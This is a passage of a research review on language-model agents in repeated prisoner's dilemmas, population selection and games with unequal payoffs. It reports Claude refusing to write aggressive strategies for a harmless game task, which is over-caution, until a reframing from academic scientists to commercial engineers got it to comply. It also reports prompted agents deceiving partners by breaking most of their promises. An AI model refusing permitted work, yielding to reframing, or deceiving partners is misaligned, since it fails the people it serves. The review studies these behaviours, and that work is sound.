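Wording changes that aren't meant to affect play can also affect it. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave models a persona, a short description of a character to play, and varied only its presentation. In ten-round games between two GPT-5.2 agents, cooperation fell from 98.2% with a plain version of the persona to 23.0% with a more descriptive one. The largest difference between persona formats was 77.7 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Presenting the game in moral terms or as a matter of risk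 changed cooperation by at most 19.3 points, and changing how the prompt presented the history of play usually had an even smaller effect.

For GPT-5.2, the same change of persona shifted cooperation by only 27 points on average against four fixed programs. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were also more sensitive to the change when they played their own copies, while DeepSeek-V3.2 was less sensitive. Reciprocity probably explains much of the greater sensitivity. If a new wording makes one agent slightly more likely to defect, a partner that retaliates will defect more too, which gives the first agent further reason to defect. Three of the four fixed programs ignored the model's moves, so they could not amplify the change. Testing an agent against simple programs may therefore give its designer false confidence about how it will behave with other agents.

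### Against 240 classical strategies

Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, put language models into a tournament with 240 classical strategies. Each pair played twenty times, and matches lasted either 50 rounds, which the players knew, or an uncertain number with δ = 0.95. They report that the models did as well as the best classical strategies or better and, like successful strategies, were nice, retaliated when provoked and were often generous.

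The comparison with TFT is less impressive than it sounds because Singh and colleagues measured success partly by matches won. TFT can never win a match, so any strategy that sometimes exploits an opponent will beat it on that measure. They also don't name the models in the main text, so the result is hard to compare with others.

In a second experiment, the opponent switched strategy in the middle of a match. When it changed from cooperating to defecting, the models' cooperation immediately dropped by about 20% and then slowly recovered. It is unclear whether the models adapted faster than people. In their results table, Singh and colleagues report that the models took 3.7 rounds to adapt and the ten human participants took 5.4, but in their introduction they describe the models as slower. They also conclude that people cooperated more in the long run, but the table shows people cooperating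 less after a switch (62.3%, against 66.8% for the models).

That table also reports that people cooperated 78.5% of the time against opponents that didn't switch strategy, and earned 4.12. If 4.12 means points per round, it must be wrong, because a player who cooperates that often can average at most 3.43 under the stated payoffs. The experiment shows that models react when an opponent changes strategy, but its figures are too inconsistent to show how well they react.

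### Newer models and the last round

de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, which reason at length before answering. The models played 20 rounds against a program that used either an extortionate or a generous strategy. They also saw a picture of the opponent's face after each round, and learned beforehand whether it had a cooperative reputation, a competitive one or none.

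On average, the three models cooperated in 91.2% of rounds with generous opponents and 17.7% with extortionate ones. They distinguished between the two much more sharply than the students in Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski's experiment did, although the payoffs and game length differed. Reputation mattered less than behaviour. The models cooperated 61.9% of the time with opponents who had a good reputation and 41.5% with those who had a bad one. The facial expressions had no clear overall effect on these models, though they had influenced older ones.

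The models differed most in the last round. Against generous opponents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected, as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 respectively had done in Pal and colleagues' ten-round games. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the opponent had a good reputation and sometimes cooperated if it had a bad one. De Melo and colleagues point out that an opponent who knows which model it faces could time its defection accordingly. For example, it could safely exploit Claude Sonnet 4.6 by defecting in the final round, and it would also do better to defect then against GPT-5.2.

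Models from different developers also behave differently in other games. Across 38 games and 25 models, Affonso (2026) measured cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and found that the developer was the best predictor of how cooperative a model was. Model size may also matter. *LLMs play prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post about some 10,000 repeated games between more than 100 models, reports that smaller models defected more than larger ones from the same series.

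Published tests lag behind the models in use. As of early December 2026, no one seems to have published a test of GPT-6 or the Claude Fable models in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The last-round pattern has held across two generations of Claude and GPT models, but Llama's behaviour has changed too much between versions to assume that such patterns will last.

### Do the models reason or recall?

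Language models are trained on a large literature about the prisoner's dilemma, including many accounts of Axelrod's tournaments. A model that retaliates and forgives might be working out which strategy scores best in the current game, or it might be reproducing a strategy from its training data. A reproduced strategy could fail when a deployed agent faces a situation that the literature doesn't cover.

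Many experimenters try to get around this with neutral wording. Pal and colleagues used L and R, and Akata and colleagues used arbitrary letters. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) uses blue and yellow, although its prompt describes the models as human decision-makers who cannot easily work out the best strategy. By contrast, the prompt in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) uses the words "Cooperate" and "Defect". It also mentions that either player may sometimes make an unintended move, the kind of hint that made GPT-4 more forgiving.

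Neutral labels avoid the moral connotations of a word like "defect", so an experimenter can compare the two wordings to see how much the word matters. But a model can still recognise the game, because payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1 identify it almost as clearly as its name does. In de Melo and colleagues' experiment, the options were called "Project Green" and "Project Blue" and the payoffs differed from Axelrod's, but all three newer models still referred to tit-for-tat when explaining their moves. These explanations may not describe how the models reached their decisions, but they show that the models connected the relabelled game with the literature.

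Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) varied the chance that the game would end, to make it harder for models to rely on a memorised sequence of moves. But cooperating less in shorter games is standard textbook advice, so a model could remember that as well.

Games that look familiar but need a different answer are a better test. De Melo and colleagues used the harmony game, in which cooperating earns more whatever the other player does. Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o cooperated only about 60% of the time, often because they tried to match the opponent's last move. That makes sense in a prisoner's dilemma but is a mistake in the harmony game. The three newer models cooperated every time. They still did better than the older models when the researchers limited their reasoning before answering, so part of the improvement probably comes from training rather than from working through the payoffs.

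Pal and colleagues also tried a less familiar version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which they told the models the outcomes of the last two rounds. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and GPT-5 still produced partner strategies, which is some evidence that they can do more than repeat well-known rules. But Claude Sonnet 4 no longer played Forgiver. When it was told only that it had just exploited its partner, it always returned to cooperation, but it always defected again if it was also told that both had cooperated in the round before.

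Two copies of this new strategy would never recover from a single mistaken defection. They would end up alternating between mutual defection and one player exploiting the other, averaging 1.75 points each per round. If the model had reasoned out how to repair cooperation, one more fact about the past would probably not have stopped it from doing so. Its single-round answers seem more likely to come from a familiar rule that the extra information disrupted.

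Models can also make reasoning errors that don't come from memory. Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, tested small open models against extortionate and generous programs and examined the written reasoning of one of them, Qwen3-8B. The model used p for the probability that the opponent would cooperate, and calculated that cooperating would earn 3p points and defecting 4p + 1. It defected because 4p + 1 is always larger.

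The arithmetic is correct for one round. In a repeated game, however, p depends on the model's own moves, because a reciprocating opponent will cooperate less after a defection. Jung and colleagues then added a sentence reminding the model that the best move in a single round may not give the highest total over the whole game. With the reminder, Qwen3-8B's cooperation rate was 80 percentage points higher with generous opponents than with extortionate ones, up from 53 points without it. Qwen3-8B could already reciprocate, but without the reminder it often treated each round as if it were the only one. The reminder did not help Llama 3.1 8B, which doesn't reason at length before answering and cooperated more after being exploited than after mutual cooperation.

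## What happens in populations of language-model agents?

People who use AI agents can see roughly how well their agents do and can switch to another model or prompt. If they copy whatever earns the most, the mix of agents changes over time, much as the mix of strategies did in Axelrod's ecological simulation. An agent that reciprocates well with one partner may spread through the population or disappear from it.

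### Two models of selection

Researchers mostly use one of two standard models of this copying. Replicator dynamics describes a population so large that luck averages out. Each type's share grows or shrinks according to how far its score lies above or below the average:

rate of change of xᵢ = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄).

Here xᵢ is the share of type i, fᵢ is its average score against the current mix, and f̄ is the average score of the whole population. Axelrod's simulation was a version of this with separate generations.

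The Moran process describes a small population, where luck matters. Everyone plays everyone else. The process then picks one player to copy, with probability proportional to its score, and the copy replaces a player picked at random. This continues until only one type is left. If scores made no difference, each type would take over with probability equal to its starting share, so a type that starts with 8 of the 12 players would take over 67% of the time. Selection favours that type only if it takes over more often than that.

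When eight ALLD players and four TFT players play matches of 1,000 rounds, the TFT players average 1.55 points per round, because they earn 3 per round against one another, while the ALLD players average 1.00. Under replicator dynamics, TFT would always take over from this starting point. In the Moran process, TFT takes over in 80% of runs, and ALLD takes over in the other 20% by chance.

### When the future gets shorter

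In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) put language models into evolving populations with ten hand-written strategies, including TFT, grim trigger and WSLS. Most of their seven tournaments began with 24 agents, two of each kind. Every pair played a match, and each kind's numbers then changed in proportion to the square of its relative score, which exaggerates differences in score. The prompts included the chance that a match would end after each round. The models made almost 32,000 decisions in all, and the table shows how often they cooperated.

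| Tournament | δ | Gemini | OpenAI's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older models | 0.9 | 63.1% | 80.9% |
| Older models | 0.75 | 47.3% | 80.2% |
| Newer models | 0.9 | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| Newer models | 0.75 | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| Newer models | 0.25 | 2.2% | 95.7% |
| Newer models, with a random player added each phase | 0.9 | 84.4% | 87.3% |
| Three companies' models, a Bayesian program and a random player | 0.9 | 92.5% | 95.7% |

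The older models were Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the newer ones were Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini. The last tournament also included Claude 3 Haiku, which cooperated 95.8% of the time.

At δ = 0.25, the average match lasts 1.33 rounds. Neither TFT nor grim trigger can deter defection in a game this short, so Gemini was right to defect. It grew from 2 of the 24 agents to 16, while GPT-4o mini had died out by the third phase. The other eight survivors played suspicious tit-for-tat, which always defects against a defector, so Gemini's success left nearly every agent earning 1 point per round.

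GPT-4o mini's 95.7% mostly reflects its habit of opening with cooperation. At δ = 0.25, three-quarters of all moves are opening moves, so the model had few chances to retaliate. This helps explain why, oddly, it cooperated more in the shortest games than in the longest. Opening with cooperation was still a mistake that lowered its score.

Longer games changed the populations much less. With the newer models and δ = 0.9, a hand-written Bayesian program grew the most, from two agents to seven, while GPT-4o mini grew to three and Gemini stayed at two. The program infers which of four simple strategies its opponent is probably using and plays the best reply. At δ = 0.75, the number of agents of each kind did not change in five phases. Payne and Alloui-Cros suggest that this value balances the incentives to cooperate and to exploit, but rounding may explain the result just as well. A kind with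 two agents gains a third only if it scores about 12% above the average, and loses one only if it scores about 13% below.

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament once, using small models that their makers have long since replaced. The collapse at δ = 0.25 is too large to be due to chance, though a gain or loss of one agent could easily be. Their results are better evidence of how δ affects a population than of how Gemini or GPT plays today.

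### Models that write whole strategies

A user can also have a model write a complete strategy in advance. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies, and had GPT-4o turn them all into code. They did this with three kinds of prompt. One asked for a strategy directly, one also had the model criticise and rewrite its answer, and one disguised the game as a story, such as a trade negotiation. Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy for a story about academic scientists sharing their findings, but it stopped refusing when the researchers changed the scientists to commercial engineers.

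The cooperative and neutral strategies mostly opened with cooperation and then played something close to tit-for-tat. Because they behaved so similarly, which of the two wins matters much less than how often the aggressive agents take over.

Willis and colleagues ran the Moran process with twelve agents. Each agent had an attitude and, for every match, randomly drew one of the 25 strategies with that attitude. Selection could therefore favour an attitude but not a particular strategy within it.

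Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two versions of Gemini (3.1 Pro and 2.5 Flash), with 500 runs per condition. *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) then tested four Chinese models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1. The table shows the average percentage of runs that aggressive agents won, with the range across models and prompts in brackets.

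| Starting population | If scores made no difference | 2025 models | Newer Western models | Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers, no noise | 33 | 13 (4–19) | 13 (2–27) | 13 (1–23) |
| Equal numbers, 10% noise | 33 | 23 (15–37) | 29 (14–40) | 35 (25–44) |
| 8 of 12 aggressive, no noise | 67 | 46 (35–66) | 42 (12–65) | 42 (17–70) |
| 8 of 12 aggressive, 10% noise | 67 | 57 (41–63) | 65 (52–77) | 68 (55–80) |

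Without noise, aggressive agents did badly from an equal start in all three groups. Among the newer Western models, cooperative agents won most often in 10 of the 12 model-prompt combinations, and neutral agents won most often in the other two.

For the Chinese models, cooperative agents led in only 6 of 12 combinations, but the count rose to 9 when Zúñiga Bolívar had a different model write the code for about a tenth of the strategies. The aggressive agents' share of wins changed by no more than four percentage points.

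The results also don't support treating Chinese models as one group. With the direct prompt, equal numbers and no noise, aggressive agents won from 1% (Qwen3-Max) to 9% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) of runs with the Chinese models and from 2% to 14% with the Western models. Both groups averaged 5%.

Self-criticism had a more consistent effect. With an aggressive majority and no noise, it raised the aggressive win rate for all eight models tested in 2026, including from 12% to 59% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the rewriting also made the "aggressive" strategies far more cooperative. Two of Claude's aggressive strategies averaged 2.43 points per round against each other after rewriting, up from 1.00. A strategy counts as aggressive if its prompt asked for aggression, however it plays, so a population taken over by aggressive strategies can end up close to full cooperation or stuck in mutual defection.

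### Why noise weakens selection

With noise and an aggressive majority, aggressive agents won 52% to 77% of runs with the newer Western models. They started with 67% of the places in the population and won 65% of runs on average, so selection barely affected the outcome. Zúñiga Bolívar counts two of the twelve combinations above 67%, but the published results contain three. The third is Gemini 3.1 Pro with the disguised prompt, at 70%.

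The earlier population of eight defectors and four TFT players shows how this happens. If one move in ten goes wrong, two TFT players average 2.25 points against each other instead of 3. TFT players also sometimes cooperate with defectors, either by mistake or in response to a defector's mistaken cooperation. The TFT players now average 1.49 points and the defectors 1.40, compared with 1.55 and 1.00 without noise. The defectors' chance of taking over rises from 20% to 54%. If the four TFT players used grim trigger instead, they would soon defect against everyone and lose nearly all their advantage, so the defectors would take over close to 67% of the time.

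Qwen3-Max's strategies from the direct prompt closely matched the noise-free calculation. The aggressive ones never cooperated, and the scores were almost exactly those of ALLD against TFT or grim trigger. When aggressive agents started in the majority, they won 19% of runs without noise. With noise they won 77%, which is more than they would win against either TFT or grim trigger. The cooperative strategies that Qwen3-Max wrote for the noisy game were probably easy to exploit.

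Language models can explain themselves, which gives them another remedy for noise besides forgiveness. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* describes 30-round matches between agents running on a small model, Gemma 3 12B, in which 10% of moves went wrong. Some agents were prompted to be benevolent, some to deceive, and some only to maximise their payoff. When the agents could send messages, the payoff maximisers returned to cooperation after mutual defection 22% of the time, compared with 9% without messages. Agents told to deceive broke 84% of their promises to cooperate.

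The researchers then fed the average scores into replicator dynamics. They had only 15 games for each pairing, so they resampled the games 2,000 times to see how much the results varied. Without messages, a population of deceivers was stable in 26% of the resamples. With messages, the deceivers died out and benevolent agents usually took over. Messages helped because a player could stop cooperating with a partner who had broken too many promises.

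### Groups in which nobody can punish one player

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied much larger populations in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write selfish and public-spirited strategies for three group games. In the first, players contribute to a shared fund; in the second, they must together contribute enough to prevent a disaster; and in the third, they harvest a resource that can run out. A population of 512 agents played in groups of 4 or 64, and agents tended to imitate others who earned more. The table shows how much of the possible welfare the populations achieved, from 0% for the worst outcome to 100% for the best.

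| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared fund | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% |

In groups of 64, selfish agents made up 81% to 91% of the final population. Zúñiga Bolívar notes the apparent conflict with the Moran results and suggests that population size or selection method might explain it. Neither explains the difference between the two columns, because both used 512 agents and the same imitation rule and differed only in group size.

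Group size matters partly because the players are anonymous. They see only how many others cooperated in the last round, so a player who wants to punish one free-rider has to stop cooperating with everybody. In a pair, this hurts only the defector, but in a group of 64 it hurts 63 players, most of whom may have cooperated and may retaliate in turn.

Players also have a stronger incentive to free-ride in the larger groups. In the shared-fund game, the fund doubles each contribution and divides it equally. A player who contributes 1 point gets back half a point in a group of 4, but a thirty-second of a point in a group of 64. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of this incentive from the effect of losing targeted retaliation.

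The messaging experiment had a similar result. When its agents moved from pairs to groups of four that maintained a shared resource, the benevolent agents could no longer withhold cooperation from only the deceiver, and messages helped the deceivers. Without messages, one deceiver among three benevolent agents earned 3.76 points per round and the others earned 2.14 each. With messages, the deceiver earned 7.13 and the others 1.38.

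### Repetition compared with other mechanisms

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared repeated play with other arrangements that might make cooperation worthwhile. They used six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Every combination of models played, and each model had instructions to maximise its own points. The experiment produced more than 50,000 decisions in four games:

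- a prisoner's dilemma with T, R, P and S of 3, 2, 1 and 0
- the traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers choose prices and each gains by slightly undercutting the other
- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns
- a public goods game in which three players decide whether to contribute to a shared fund

In a single round with no mechanism to support cooperation, every model except GPT-4o nearly always defected. Tewolde and colleagues then tried four kinds of mechanism. Under repetition, players kept the same partners, saw the last three rounds and faced a δ of 0.8. Under reputation, players met new partners every round and saw those partners' recent games. In another version, they also saw the recent games of the partners' earlier partners, and so on.

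Under mediation, a player could delegate its decision to a mediator that announced its rule in advance. For example, a mediator might cooperate for both players if both delegated, and defect for a player who delegated alone. Under contracts, players agreed on payments to each other that depended on their moves. In both cases, the models proposed the rules themselves and voted on which proposal to use.

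In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column gives the average after 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveller's dilemma | Trust | Public goods | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
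| Reputation, partner's own games | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, earlier partners' games too | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Repetition looks clearly worse than contracts on average, but it comes close in the prisoner's dilemma and does better in the trust game. It falls furthest behind in the public goods game, where a player can't punish one partner without also hurting the other.

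Permanent punishment would sustain cooperation at δ = 0.5 or less in three of the games and at 0.625 in the trust game. The players faced δ = 0.8, so the value of δ was not the obstacle. Unlike repetition, mediation and contracts also need somebody to carry out the mediator's moves or enforce the payments. TFT first attracted attention because it works without such an enforcer.

Selection lowered the average from 0.07 to 0.02 without a mechanism and raised it to 0.99 with repetition. Without a mechanism, GPT-4o's occasional cooperation lowered its score, so it lost its place in the population. With repetition, the models that cooperated reliably with one another did best, while GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B scored lowest against the final population. This agrees with Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, in which copying the winners destroyed cooperation at δ = 0.25 but left much of it intact in longer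 games.

The 0.99 figure covers only six general-purpose models, none of them built to exploit the others. Tewolde and colleagues leave purpose-built agents to future work. Replicator dynamics also has no random drift, so it can't reproduce the slow spread of unconditional cooperators that lets defectors invade a population of reciprocators.

### Why changing partners hurts reciprocity

Reputation did much worse than repetition even though players could see what their partners had done. In theory, players can sustain cooperation with strangers by punishing anyone with a bad record. But punishing a defector also means defecting. A later partner who sees that defection, but not the history behind it, may mistake the punisher for a cheat and punish it in turn.

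The models did worse when they had information about earlier partners, even though it should solve this problem by showing whether a defection was justified. *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* (Tewolde) suggests that the extra history became clutter and that the models had no agreed norm for interpreting it. The experiment tested only two versions of reputation, so presenting the history differently or giving the models an explicit norm might work better.

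The models' behaviour towards strangers fits this explanation. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. They also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history, so players had little reason to build a good record.

Changing partners weakens TFT if new partners know nothing about a player's past. Suppose the game continues with probability δ after each round, and when it does, a player keeps its partner with probability s and otherwise meets a new TFT player. The player then faces retaliation for a defection in the next round with probability δs, compared with δ if its partner is fixed. With Axelrod's payoffs, TFT deters defection only if δs is at least 2/3, so at δ = 0.9 players must keep the same partner at least 74% of the time. If partners change every round, a defector earns 5 points per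 round from a population of TFT players and a cooperator earns 3, however long the game lasts.

Players who can leave a match can also punish a defector by walking away, but this hurts the defector only if it can't easily find another partner that will cooperate. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, let agents end a match after any round and limited the total number of rounds each could play. Two of the three small models they tested cooperated most when repeated play was combined with rivalry between teams. Agents could leave under every condition, so the experiment doesn't show how the option to leave affected cooperation.

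### Cheap new identities

An agent that can easily change its name can escape retaliation even when its partners stay the same. It can defect and then return as a stranger, which in effect sets s to zero for that agent, so no value of δ will deter it. TFT is especially vulnerable because it always cooperates with strangers, including a defector with a new name. None of the experiments described here let agents discard a bad record this way, but the models in *CoopEval* would have rewarded an agent for doing so, since they treated newcomers much better than recent defectors.

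Charging for new identities deters defection if the price is at least (T − R)/δ, because a defector gains T − R by defecting and pays for a new identity only if there is another round. With the standard payoffs and δ = 0.9, the minimum price is about 2.2 points.

Established players could also make newcomers earn their trust by defecting against each one in its first round and cooperating afterwards only if it cooperated in that round. An agent that keeps defecting and changing its name then alternates between 5 points and 0, as it would by alternating between defection and cooperation against TFT under one name. This restores the original threshold of δ = 2/3, but every honest newcomer loses 3 points in its first round.

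Neither remedy fully protects a reputation system, because one operator can run several identities that cooperate with each other to build good records and then use those records to exploit outsiders. Southampton's programs had to recognise their teammates through a coded series of moves, but an operator who controls all the accounts would not need a code. Reciprocity between agents on an open platform therefore depends partly on how hard the platform makes it to open a new account and whether it carries a person's record over to their new accounts.

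## What happens when one side has more to gain or less to fear?

Two equally skilled agents can have different amounts at stake. One may have other partners to turn to, more resources to contribute, or less interest in what happens later. Retaliation deters a player only if that player would lose enough when the other stops cooperating, so a reciprocator that deters most opponents may fail to deter one with little to lose.

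### A threshold for each player

Let each player i have its own payoffs Tᵢ, Rᵢ, Pᵢ and Sᵢ and its own δᵢ. A player facing TFT compares only its own possible scores, so the two conditions for equal players now apply to each player separately:

δᵢ ≥ (Tᵢ − Rᵢ)/(Tᵢ − Pᵢ) and δᵢ ≥ (Tᵢ − Rᵢ)/(Rᵢ − Sᵢ).

As before, the left-hand condition deters steady defection and the right-hand one deters alternation. Two TFT players are in equilibrium only if each meets both conditions, so one player meeting them easily doesn't make up for the other failing.

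Suppose a strong agent gets 2.5 points from mutual defection instead of 1, perhaps because it can find most of what it needs elsewhere. Its other payoffs are the standard ones. It needs a δ of at least 2/2.5, or 0.8, while its ordinary partner still needs only 2/3. The table shows what each can expect to earn against TFT when δ is 0.75:

| Plan against TFT | Strong agent (P = 2.5) | Ordinary agent (P = 1) |
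|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 12 | 12 |
| Always defect | 12.5 | 8 |
| Alternate, defecting first | 11.4 | 11.4 |

Only the strong agent gains by defecting. It gains just half a point, but its TFT partner's total falls from 12 points to 3.

If one player had more to gain, with a T of 5.4 and otherwise standard payoffs, it would also need a δ of 0.8, but below that value it would profit from alternating, not from steady defection. Its partner could deter it by punishing for longer, since grim trigger works against this player from a δ of about 0.55. Longer punishment doesn't deter the strong agent, which has less to fear, because its best plan already leads to permanent mutual defection. *Social dilemmas among unequals* (Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues, 2019) proves for a broad class of games that if grim trigger can't sustain full cooperation, no other strategy can.

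The strong agent's partner can still get partial cooperation. At δ = 0.75, the partner can accept a defection in every sixth round and threaten to defect forever if the strong agent defects more often. The strong agent then does best by cooperating in the other five rounds. It averages 3.33 points per round and its partner averages 2.5, compared with the 1 point the partner would get from mutual defection.

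As the strong agent's P rises towards R, TFT needs a longer game to deter it from defecting. The game must last at least five rounds on average if P is 2.5, eleven if P is 2.8 and twenty-one if P is 2.9. Once P reaches 3, the strong agent earns as much from mutual defection as from mutual cooperation, so TFT cannot deter it by withholding cooperation, however long the game lasts.

### Unequal patience

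If δ is only the chance of another round, it is the same for both players. But they may value later points differently, so each player's δᵢ is the continuation probability multiplied by that player's discount factor.

Suppose the continuation probability is 0.9 and one agent has a discount factor of 0.7. Its δᵢ is the product, 0.63, which is too low for TFT to keep it cooperating. The agent values alternating between defection and cooperation at 8.3 points and steady cooperation at 8.1. Its partner may have a δᵢ of 0.9, but that affects only the partner's own incentive to cooperate. The partner could switch to grim trigger, which would deter this agent from defecting because its δᵢ is above 1/2. If the agent's δᵢ were below 1/2, no threat to withhold cooperation would keep it cooperating in every round.

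Unequal patience also allows bargains that TFT would prevent. Suppose one agent has a δᵢ of 0.8 and the other 0.99. The impatient agent defects alone in round one, the patient agent defects alone in rounds six and seven, and both cooperate in every other round.

The impatient agent gains 2 points at once and later gives up 3 points twice, a loss it values at only 1.8 points in round one. The patient agent gives up 3 points at once and later gains 2 points twice, which it values at 3.8. Both therefore prefer this plan to steady cooperation, and the threat of permanent defection is enough to make the impatient agent accept its later losses. If the patient agent played TFT, it would retaliate in round two and the plan would fail.

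### When the same move does different amounts of harm

Answering one defection with another is fair only if both do about the same harm. Suppose that agents A and B each give up 1 point by cooperating, but that A's cooperation is worth 2 points to B and B's is worth 6 points to A. If A defects once, B loses 2 points, and A then loses 6 when B retaliates. If B defects first, A loses 6 points but can make B lose only 2 by defecting in return.

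A proportional response could mean matching the harm, in which case B would retaliate against only one in three of A's defections, while A would answer each of B's with three of its own. It could also mean retaliating just often enough to make defection unprofitable. A saves 1 point by defecting but loses 6 in the next round if B retaliates, so at δ = 0.9 B needs to answer only 19% of A's defections, while A would have to answer 56% of B's.

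The second approach amounts to generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) with a different forgiveness rate for each player. B can safely forgive about 81% of defections and A about 44%, so both recover from mistakes sooner than TFT players would. But each agent has to know the other's payoffs, which TFT does not require, and either might gain by misreporting its own.

### People in unequal games

Multiplying all of one player's payoffs by the same number leaves its thresholds unchanged, because they depend only on ratios between payoff differences. An agent that cares only about its own points should therefore play the same way whether its partner earns the same amount or 50% more, but people play differently in the two cases.

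Beckenkamp, Hennig-Schmidt and Maier-Rigaud (2007), in *Cooperation in Symmetric and Asymmetric Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, had 27 pairs of students play 40 rounds each. In one game both players had low payoffs, in another both had payoffs 50% higher, and in the mixed game one player had the low payoffs and the other had the higher ones. The last three columns show how often players cooperated, how often both cooperated in the same round, and how many pairs kept up mutual cooperation for more than 20 rounds.

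| Game | T, R, P, S | Cooperation | Mutual cooperation | Pairs with a long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both low | 12, 8, 4, 0 | 70.0% | 65% | 7 of 9 |
| Both high | 18, 12, 6, 0 | 59.2% | 48% | 4 of 9 |
| Mixed | One player each | 38.8% | 22% | 1 of 9 |

Every player in all three games has a threshold of 1/2. The students also knew which round was the last, so backward induction predicts defection in all three. Neither the threshold nor backward induction explains why the students cooperated less in the mixed game, which suggests they were comparing their payoffs with each other's. In that game, the low-payoff player ended mutual cooperation by defecting alone nine times, and the high-payoff player did so twice. After mutual defection, the high-payoff player returned to cooperation 28 times and the low-payoff player 11 times.

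With nine pairs per game, this is weak evidence by itself, and the difference between the mixed and high-payoff games could be due to chance. Most of the earlier experiments that Beckenkamp and colleagues review had similar results. In a 1973 experiment by Sheposh and Gallo, players cooperated 39% of the time with equal payoffs and 31% when one player's payoffs were tripled, and most of the drop came from the player who earned less. Talley found in 1974 that knowing both players' payoffs raised cooperation in equal games and lowered it in unequal ones, as one would expect if comparing payoffs is what makes players in unequal games cooperate less. However, a 1964 experiment by Schellenberg found no significant difference.

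The players in the mixed game could each have averaged 9 points per round if the high-payoff player had always cooperated and the low-payoff player had defected in every fourth round. No pair found this pattern. One pair took turns defecting for the last 20 rounds, which gave them 9 and 6 points per round, although steady cooperation would have given them 12 and 8. In other experiments, unequal partners found such patterns more easily when they could send messages.

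Fairness and deterrence can require opposite concessions. The player who earns more has to tolerate some defections to equalise payoffs, but the partner who earns less has to tolerate some to keep the strong agent in the earlier example cooperating. Two TFT players can't make either concession. The psychologist Keith Murnighan argued in 1991 that findings from games with unequal payoffs cast doubt on Axelrod's claim that his results would also hold in such games.

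The order of moves can matter too. In *Asymmetric payoffs in simultaneous and sequential prisoner's dilemma games*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2007) also found that unequal payoffs reduced cooperation when both players moved at once. When one player moved first, cooperation was highest if that player had the lower payoffs.

### When some inequality helps

Players can also differ in how much they can contribute and how productive their contributions are. In the two-player version of the game that Hauser and colleagues studied, each player receives a fixed number of tokens every round and decides how many to put into a shared fund. The fund multiplies each contribution by that player's productivity and splits the result equally between the two players. With a productivity of 1.6, for example, contributing one token returns 0.8 to each player, so the contributor loses 0.2.

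Let eᵢ be player i's tokens and rᵢ its productivity, and let j be the other player. Full cooperation can be an equilibrium only if, for each player,

δ rⱼeⱼ/2 ≥ (1 − rᵢ/2) eᵢ.

The left side is what player i would lose in the next round if the other player stopped contributing, weighted by the chance of a next round. The right side is what player i saves by contributing nothing now. A player with many tokens saves more by withholding them, and a partner with few tokens can withhold little in return.

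Hauser and colleagues tested five combinations, each with about 40 pairs of people recruited online. Each player knew the other's tokens and productivity. The table lists player 1's figure first and includes the δ each player needs under the condition above. The surplus is the percentage by which the pair's earnings exceeded their original tokens.

| Combination | Tokens | Productivity | δ needed | Tokens contributed | Surplus |
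|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 50, 50 | 1.6, 1.6 | 0.25, 0.25 | 72.2% | 43.3% |
| Unequal tokens | 75, 25 | 1.6, 1.6 | 0.75, 0.08 | 49.0% | 29.4% |
| Unequal productivity | 50, 50 | 1.9, 1.3 | 0.08, 0.37 | 72.8% | 43.8% |
| Aligned | 75, 25 | 1.9, 1.3 | 0.23, 0.12 | 73.5% | 55.1% |
| Misaligned | 25, 75 | 1.9, 1.3 | 0.03, none | 45.5% | 23.1% |

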